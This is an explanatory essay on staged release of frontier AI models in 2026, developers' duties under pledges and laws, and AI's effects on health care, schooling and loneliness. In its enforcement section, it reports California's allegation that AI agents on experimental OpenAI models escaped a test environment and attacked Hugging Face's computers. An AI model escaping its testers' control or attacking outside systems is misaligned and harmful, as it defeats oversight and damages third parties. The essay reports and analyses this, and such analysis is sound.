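Staged release returned in 2026, mainly because models had become very good at finding flaws in software. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also committed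 up to $100 million in free use of the model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a public version, Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, but had stronger safeguards. The system passed risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

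Almost at once, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying. By October Anthropic was offering vetted security teams a newer model, Mythos 5.1, through a programme with three levels of access.

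OpenAI also restricted releases. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* (Harvey, 2026) describes a June preview that raised questions about the government's involvement and who gets powerful models first. In September, the company introduced its next major model in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), starting with selected cybersecurity and business customers (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Later that month, it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

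OpenAI published the weights of each version of GPT-2 in 2019, so it could not take any of them back. In these 2026 releases, the companies kept the models on computers they controlled and widened access from one group of users to another. This meant they could stop if something went wrong, as Anthropic's suspension in June showed.

### Testing the case for staged release

The case for staged release holds only if early versions or early users reveal something about the full release, other people can use the delay to adapt, and rivals do not release something similar in the meantime.

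Early versions of a model can help developers foresee the effects of later ones, as GPT-2's partly did. Its four versions had much in common, and readers' credibility ratings rose by less with each increase in size, so the 774-million-parameter version was a good guide to the largest. OpenAI's tests also found no significant difference between those two in bias about gender, race or religion. But detectors trained on the smaller versions did worse on text from the larger ones, so anyone who had prepared using only the model released in February would have been less ready for the one released in November.

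A large jump in ability makes earlier models a poorer guide to a new model's social impacts. GPT-4 was bad at writing exploits in 2023, but three years later Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws and write many exploits without human help. Anthropic still planned to try new safeguards first on a weaker model, a version of Claude Opus, because a failure there would do less damage. This could show whether the safeguards worked, but not everything that people might attempt with a stronger model.

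**Delay lets others adapt.** The evidence for this is better for software flaws, which somebody can usually repair, than for fake news. Software maintainers fixed a flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. By June 2026 Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but they could find them faster than people could check and repair them, so some of the time gained was spent waiting for repairs. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, far more than the 200 or so organisations with access. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, still thought that giving them extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

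Adapting to convincing fake text is much harder. Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, considered the options in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. Websites could verify every user, but people would lose their anonymity. Readers could trust only people they knew, but this would strengthen echo chambers. Longer and more complicated posts might be harder to fake, but only until the models improved. Zelikman did not believe any particular number of months would be enough for the law and AI researchers to catch up. He still supported withholding GPT-2, partly to give lawmakers a chance to respond.

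**Rivals may release a similar model first.** In 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published a model similar to the largest GPT-2 before OpenAI released it, partly to demonstrate that others could build one. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also reproduced GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. His decision could not keep such a model private once Gokaslan and Cohen had released theirs. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

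Delaying a model's release can be worthwhile if it holds back less capable misusers for a few months while others prepare. It is less likely to stop governments and large companies. In The Gradient, Zelikman acknowledged that some of those with the most to gain from misusing GPT-2 could build their own model.

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release, but on 9 June it released its own public version, Fable 5. Defenders had about two months before the public got any access to a model of this class, and they kept some advantage afterwards if Fable 5's safeguards worked.

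Those safeguards have the same base-rate problem as the text detector. Attackers are probably a small minority of users, so a filter strict enough to stop most of them is likely to catch many legitimate requests too. Axios reports that Anthropic accepted at launch that its safeguards would catch some legitimate scientific and security work, and expected this to happen less as testing continued.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity rather than safety. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, discussed this suspicion in *OpenAI's GPT-2* soon after the announcement. He believed that the company's concern was genuine but conceded that outsiders could not be sure. He also noted that withholding research makes it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results. The lack of visible misuse by November 2019 did not settle the argument, because OpenAI would have seen much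 the same thing whether its caution had worked or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

Solaiman and colleagues recommended that other developers find a principled way to weigh the benefits and harms of publication, make it easier for outside researchers to study unreleased models, and communicate more with other organisations. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon others would publish something similar, and it later struggled to find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. Lowe proposed a workshop on shared rules and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before publishing.

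In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models, because negotiating a separate agreement with each partner was slow. Anthropic's October 2026 programme does roughly this for security professionals and includes future models.

### How the expectations compare with what followed

In 2019, OpenAI listed likely uses and misuses of models like GPT-2, and in 2023 it listed the risks it had explored for GPT-4. Comparing these lists with later events gives some idea of what developers foresaw, though neither list was meant as a complete forecast.

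| Effect | Expected in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants and better chatbots | 2019 | ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026 |
| Deceptive content, including impersonation and phishing | 2019 and 2023 | AI-generated scams are well documented, but nobody knows how common they are |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2023 | GPT-4 wrote poor exploits; Mythos Preview wrote sophisticated ones in 2026 |
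| Loss of jobs | 2023 | No clear overall effect by the end of 2025, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers |
| Proofs of major open problems in mathematics | Neither | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and solve many other problems in 2026 |

OpenAI was better at foreseeing what kinds of effects its models would have than when they would happen or how large they would be. The experts who tested GPT-4's hacking skills were probably right about that model, but their findings soon became a poor guide to newer ones. OpenAI recognised this problem when it discussed jobs, and urged policymakers not to focus too much on what models could do at the time.

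In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues also predicted that language models would become easier to use. They warned that somebody would eventually build a simple public tool for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse a model, but they said it was hard to predict when. Three years later OpenAI itself released ChatGPT, which made language models easy to use for fraudsters and for pupils doing homework.

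## What developers are expected to do, and who expects it

Since 2022, developers' own recommendations, their pledges to governments and several new laws have set out what developers should do. The later documents are generally more binding but cover fewer effects. The first recommendations covered issues ranging from spam to the treatment of people who review a model's output, while the frontier-model laws in California and New York focus on disasters that could kill or injure dozens of people. None of these documents requires developers to prepare for job loss.

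### Why developers might owe preparation

The argument that developers have a duty has four premises: they know first what is coming, they can change it, they cause it, and they profit from it. Each premise supports a somewhat different duty.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it to the public. During that time only the company, its testers and its early partners could plan for the model. This is a good reason to expect developers to warn people, but they mainly know early what a model can do, not how many jobs a bank, for example, will leave unfilled. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that it is hard to forecast how, or how quickly, AI might reduce the demand for human work. Early knowledge therefore supports a duty to share test results and records of how customers use a model more than a duty to predict unemployment.

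Developers can change a model, but deployers decide how to use it. Two banks might buy the same assistant, and one might dismiss half its call-centre staff while the other keeps them all and answers the phone faster. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 said that addressing overreliance depended especially on the firms building products with the model, and urged them to explain its limits and avoid implying that it was human. This moves some of the responsibility to deployers, but they cannot retrain a model that they reach only through the developer's computers.

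It is also hard to say who causes a structural effect. A call-centre job may disappear because a developer trained a model, a software firm built a product on it, a bank bought the product and customers preferred the cheaper bank. Still, the involvement of others does not excuse any of them. When several factories pollute a river, a government can make each one limit its waste.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect because the bank's customers may benefit from the assistant, while nobody benefits from the waste. Few people think the makers of spreadsheets owed support to bookkeepers, so anyone who asks more of AI developers has to explain the difference. One explanation, from Anthropic, is that AI may become "a general substitute for labor", leaving displaced workers with few other jobs to move into. If that is wrong, developers probably owe displaced workers little more than earlier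 inventors did.

According to the premise about profit, those who gain from a change should help those who lose by it, regardless of foresight or fault. But the bank also gains by saving wages, and its customers gain if fees fall, so the premise may support a tax on everyone who benefits just as well as it supports a special charge on developers. It also gives developers no particular right to design the help. Anthropic has offered to help fund the economic measures it recommends, but it addresses those recommendations to the US government.

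One objection is that elected governments should decide which workers to compensate or which occupations to spare, because no voter gave companies that power. This is a strong reason for developers not to make such choices, but a weak reason for them not to prepare. A legislature cannot plan for a model it has never heard of, and a developer can disclose, test and pay without deciding who receives the money. There is also a practical case for legislation, since a firm that pays for retraining on its own bears a cost that its rivals avoid. Anthropic accepts that voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds all companies to the same standard.

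Together, the premises make a strong case that developers have a duty when a harm begins in their models or on their own computers. For job loss, the premises make a good case for sharing information and a reasonable case for sharing the cost, but they do not show that developers should manage the transition.

### What developers recommended to one another

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for any organisation that develops or deploys one. They asked for:

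- terms of use that ban spam, fraud and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns), and the means to enforce them, such as limits on the volume of use and approval of applications before launch;
- tests for a model's weaknesses, work to reduce bias and unsafe behaviour, and publication of the faults that remain;
- teams with varied backgrounds, public sharing of lessons about safety, and decent conditions for the people who review a model's output.

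The recommendations suited developers whose customers used models on the developers' own servers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can write the same terms of use, but it cannot limit how much text a downloaded copy produces. The three companies mentioned only the workers who help make the models and made no recommendation about workers whom their customers might replace.

In the 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI urged other developers to take four steps. The first was to use several layers of protection, in the model itself, the monitoring of its use and the design of products. The second was to plan tests and safeguards around real use, including who the users are and which languages they speak. The third was to look for abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow. The fourth was to prepare for jumps in ability after release, because users can sometimes get much more from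 the same model by training it further or prompting it to reason step by step. OpenAI also wanted assurance of sufficient safety beyond a "safety critical threshold".

OpenAI put economic effects in a separate list of subjects on which it encouraged more research, including how to make the transition smoother for society. The four steps were specific enough for a developer to start on immediately, but OpenAI assigned no one a task in its advice on the economy.

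A company faced no penalty for ignoring either set of recommendations, but outsiders could use them to judge its conduct. Public assurances about safety have since gained some legal weight.

### What developers have promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' limits, study risks to society such as bias, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies made the same commitments in September.

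Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The promise about labels did not cover text, the main output of language models. The companies also agreed to support the education and training of students and workers so that they could benefit from AI. They named no sum, date or number of people, so nobody could tell whether a company had kept this promise.

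The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Its eleven actions largely resembled the White House commitments and again included support for training workers. The main advance was a system for reporting on the code, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened in February 2025. Developers answer the same questions about how they identify risks, handle incidents and study effects on society, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies, but the OECD does not audit the answers, and participation is voluntary.

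The newest pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use goes further than most earlier pledges, which concentrated on released products. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and within existing arrangements, which leaves them a great deal of choice. They merely "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from open-weight models.

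The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and the text supports this because it sets no shared limit on risk and no penalty.

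### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places the broadest legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models for regulators and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

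Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines systemic risk widely enough to include harm to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It always requires developers to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Developers must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including those to public mental health and economic security, and assess any that they identify as systemic. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that does not follow it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

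The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

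New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), its computing and revenue thresholds match California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also register with the state. New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so the people at risk may never read them.

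A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that all three states base their oversight on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These duties mainly inform the authorities about what a developer is doing, and leave the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

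### Whether any duty covers job loss

| Source | Jobs | Information | Mental health | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, OpenAI and AI21, 2022 | Conditions for people who review output | Bans on spam and fake campaigns | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Four steps in the GPT-4 card, 2023 | Nothing; research encouraged separately | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Tests for dangerous new abilities |
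| White House commitments, 2023 | Support for training workers | Labels for AI-generated audio and images | Nothing specific | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying |
| G7 code, 2023 | Support for training workers | Disinformation; ways to identify AI content | Health in general | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; shutdown mechanisms |
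| EU duties and Code | Economic security, as a risk to consider | Large-scale manipulation | Public mental health, as a risk to consider | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| California and New York laws | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

No text in the table requires a developer to prepare for job loss. The White House and G7 documents come closest in their wording, but a promise to support training is voluntary, and a developer could keep it by offering a single free course. The European Code has more force. A regulator could argue that mass unemployment threatens economic security or society as a whole, and that a developer should assess it. But the Code does not name unemployment, and the developer is the first to judge whether a risk is systemic.

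The American definitions leave even less room for social impacts such as job losses. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose that assistants replaced 200,000 call-centre workers who each earned $40,000 a year. The lost wages would come to $8 billion a year, eight times the threshold for damage. They would still fall outside the definition, because wages are not property, the losses would result from thousands of separate decisions by employers, and the assistants would be working as their developer intended.

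The law places duties about job loss mainly on employers. In the United States, the federal WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the cause. This makes sense, because the employer chooses whom to dismiss and when. But the first official notice may come only two months before people lose their jobs, even though the developer may have seen customers automating the same work for a year. Requiring developers to publish regular figures on the tasks their customers automate would use what they already know, without making them responsible for employers' decisions.

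The frontier-model laws have a similar gap on mental health. California partly fills it with a separate law, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The operator is often, but not always, the model's developer.

### How governments enforce the duties

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, a hundred times New York's higher fine. A large developer could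 easily pay New York's fines, so the state may have to rely more on publicity or finding many violations.

New York is also hiring people to enforce its law. The office that will receive incident reports opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

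The most important enforcement case so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On its title page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and a statute on public nuisances, meaning conditions that harm or endanger a whole community.

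California argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without their usual safeguards, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties and court orders to stop the conduct and remove the danger.

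OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant monitoring. California alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the court agrees, OpenAI would be liable for describing its safeguards falsely, even if no law required it to describe them.

The usual objections to developer responsibility are weak in this case because the models were unreleased, so no deployer had chosen how to use them, and the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests. The complaint argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That argument is much easier to make about a break-in than about a bank's decision to hire fewer people.

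OpenAI disputes California's approach. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes a spokesman who said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesman added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. But in its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering a subpoena with little more than public information and redacted messages. Attorney General Rob Bonta served that subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). These remain allegations until a court rules on them. If every major laboratory does have the same problem, the suit may look selective, but that also strengthens the case for rules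 that apply to all of them.

Other states have also put pressure on the company. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the July incident. Florida had already sued in June over ChatGPT itself. According to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed the product aggressively while concealing serious risks. The Florida Office of the Attorney General bases the suit on a consumer-protection statute and common law. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* questions whether product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods, suits a system whose output changes with every conversation. Private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI over delusions and suicides they attribute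 to ChatGPT. Courts may therefore define developers' duties on mental health before legislators do.

### What Anthropic asks governments to require

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. The proposals would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one used in California and New York, and the spending test would cover a company that spends heavily on AI but doesn't yet earn much from it.

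The framework concentrates on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that they had followed it, and report on all four risks every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each would also have to hire an independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer. Under California's law, developers must describe their use of outside evaluators but don't have to hire one.

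A developer that picks its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign the best ones at random. It also accepts that there are not yet enough mature evaluators, and proposes public or pooled funding to build them up.

Anthropic wants governments to have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but offers options rather than a single design. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, governments might require the agency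 to go to court, and might bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would protect developers from arbitrary decisions but leave the government dependent on the developer and the evaluator to notice the danger.

The proposals are stricter than the state laws on evaluation and blocking, but they would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows three. Anthropic would also exempt these reports from public records laws, so the public would see a developer's own account of its tests but might not learn about later incidents.

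Job loss is not among the four risks. Anthropic deals with it in a separate economic framework, which recommends government action. Amodei, the company's chief executive, likewise proposes legislation on model testing but treats job displacement as a matter for a policy framework. This makes some sense, because no test before release can show how many people employers will lay off. But the six-monthly reports could easily include what Anthropic and its rivals know about the work their customers are automating, and the framework does not include this request. Anthropic has counted the framework as fulfilling one of its published goals, to give policymakers a roadmap, which it could meet even if no government adopted the proposals.

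Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws on catastrophic risk unless it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Congress has considered overriding state laws on other terms. A House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators proposed pairing an override with stronger federal rules, namely a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In mid-November, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, although both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

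## Health, learning and company: what users gain and what they come to depend on

Laws on advanced models concentrate on catastrophes, but most people use these models for health questions, homework help or company. The same kind of use can help one person and harm another. In a 2025 trial in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made fewer errors. Trials in schools have found both better and worse results, depending partly on how pupils used the model. It is less clear whether talking to a chatbot for company makes people lonelier, or whether lonely people talk to chatbots more.

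### Reliance, overreliance and emotional dependence

Relying on a tool is usually harmless. Drivers who rely on satnavs and accountants who rely on spreadsheets are better off for it. To tell when reliance is harmful, it helps to ask what happens when the tool makes a mistake or is taken away.

Overreliance means trusting a model more than its reliability warrants. It shows when the model makes a mistake and the user doesn't notice. It can also show when the model is unavailable, if the user has lost a skill or never learned it. In that case, the user should be compared with people who never had the tool. A translator who loses a good dictionary works more slowly, but no more slowly than one who never owned it. But if a pupil practises with a chatbot and then does worse in the exam than classmates who practised without one, using the chatbot has left the pupil worse off.

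Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a form of attachment rather than trust. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) defines it by the distress people feel when separated from a chatbot and their sense of needing it. Severe cases resemble addiction, but someone who chats every day and could miss a week without minding much is not dependent in this sense. People can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that never gets a fact wrong, so making models more accurate will not prevent it.

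### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence on health comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant there called AI Consult, which runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. Each time the clinician completes an important part, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the record and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red alert before continuing but can overrule it.

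From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the assistant handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the assistant.

After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The last figure amounts to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error, as judged by the panel, fell from about 57 to 49 per cent. Korom and colleagues estimate that using AI Consult for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would prevent about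 22,000 diagnostic and 29,000 treatment errors.

It is uncertain whether patients recovered any better. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. The panel also judged written records, and an alert that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the records without improving care. Fuller notes may partly explain why errors in history-taking fell the most, but they are less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis.

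AI Consult seems to have led to little overreliance. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which its advice caused harm. The clinicians may even have learned from it. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI group, while it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent in the other group. But Penda did not take the assistant away to see how the clinicians would manage, and eleven weeks is probably too short for skills to fade.

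The patients in Nairobi had a trained person between them and the model, but people who ask a chatbot directly do not. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If these allegations are true, both are cases of overreliance in which nobody caught the error in time. Two lawsuits can't show how often this happens, or how often a chatbot persuades somebody to see a doctor sooner.

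### When chatbots help pupils learn, and when they don't

There is plenty of research on AI in education, but most of it cannot show cause and effect. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of 1,686 papers. Only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and many of those involved university students rather than schoolchildren. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does their work for them, but that neither use improves learning consistently.

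A trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye shows that a chatbot can reduce learning. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot in four 90-minute sessions. They got better marks during practice, but on a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. The harm was smaller for another group, whose chatbot withheld the answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance.

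A trial in Sierra Leone with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 had a better result. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher, with prompts that led them through the material in steps, and then discussed it as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google helped run the trial. Because the lessons combined Gemini with pair work and discussion, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model.

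Students do not always learn more when a chatbot gives hints instead of answers. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. In one of the largest school trials in the review, with nearly 7,000 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations slowed pupils' practice without improving their learning overall. With that many pupils, the researchers would probably have noticed a large benefit.

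The most useful evidence on how students use AI on their own, outside trials organised by researchers, comes from 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. Under supervision, their odds of answering the pasteable problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. The study was not a randomised trial, but these results are what one would expect if many students were having ChatGPT do their homework.

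Students are poor judges of whether AI is helping them. Pupils aged 14 and 15 in England studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. They preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful, yet those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

Teachers can rely on AI too much as well. In England, science teachers who used ChatGPT to prepare lessons saved 25 minutes a week, with no detectable loss of quality. But when researchers gave teachers in Türkiye a chatbot for a semester, the teachers mostly used it to generate materials that they revised little. Their students, who had not been told about the chatbot, became less motivated, and exam scores fell among students whose teachers were already below average.

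Some schools are acting before better evidence is available. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Caution with young children seems reasonable, because few good studies include them. But a ban at school would rule out closely supervised lessons like those in Sierra Leone, and schools have much less control over unsupervised homework, where the ALEKS data suggest a problem.

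### Company and loneliness

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two studies, a four-week trial and an analysis of how people were already using ChatGPT.

For the trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). At the start and end, participants answered questions about their loneliness and how much they socialised. They also rated their emotional dependence on the chatbot, and any compulsive use of it, after the first week and again at the end.

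On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Both changes are weak evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because everyone in the trial used it and the season or the holidays could have had the same effect. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

More worryingly, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. A participant who went through a divorce in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

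The researchers did assign voices at random. Surprisingly, for the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded among heavy users. But people with the engaging voice chose to talk for about six minutes a day, while those who typed spent just over four, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment.

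The second study shows that ordinary usage data can mislead. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for signs of emotion in over 3 million conversations without anyone having to read them. In a separate preliminary sample, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, text conversations were more emotional than voice ones. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, which could make voice look like the cause in usage data.

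Phang and colleagues also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way. An average across all users could therefore look healthy even if a few people were in serious trouble.

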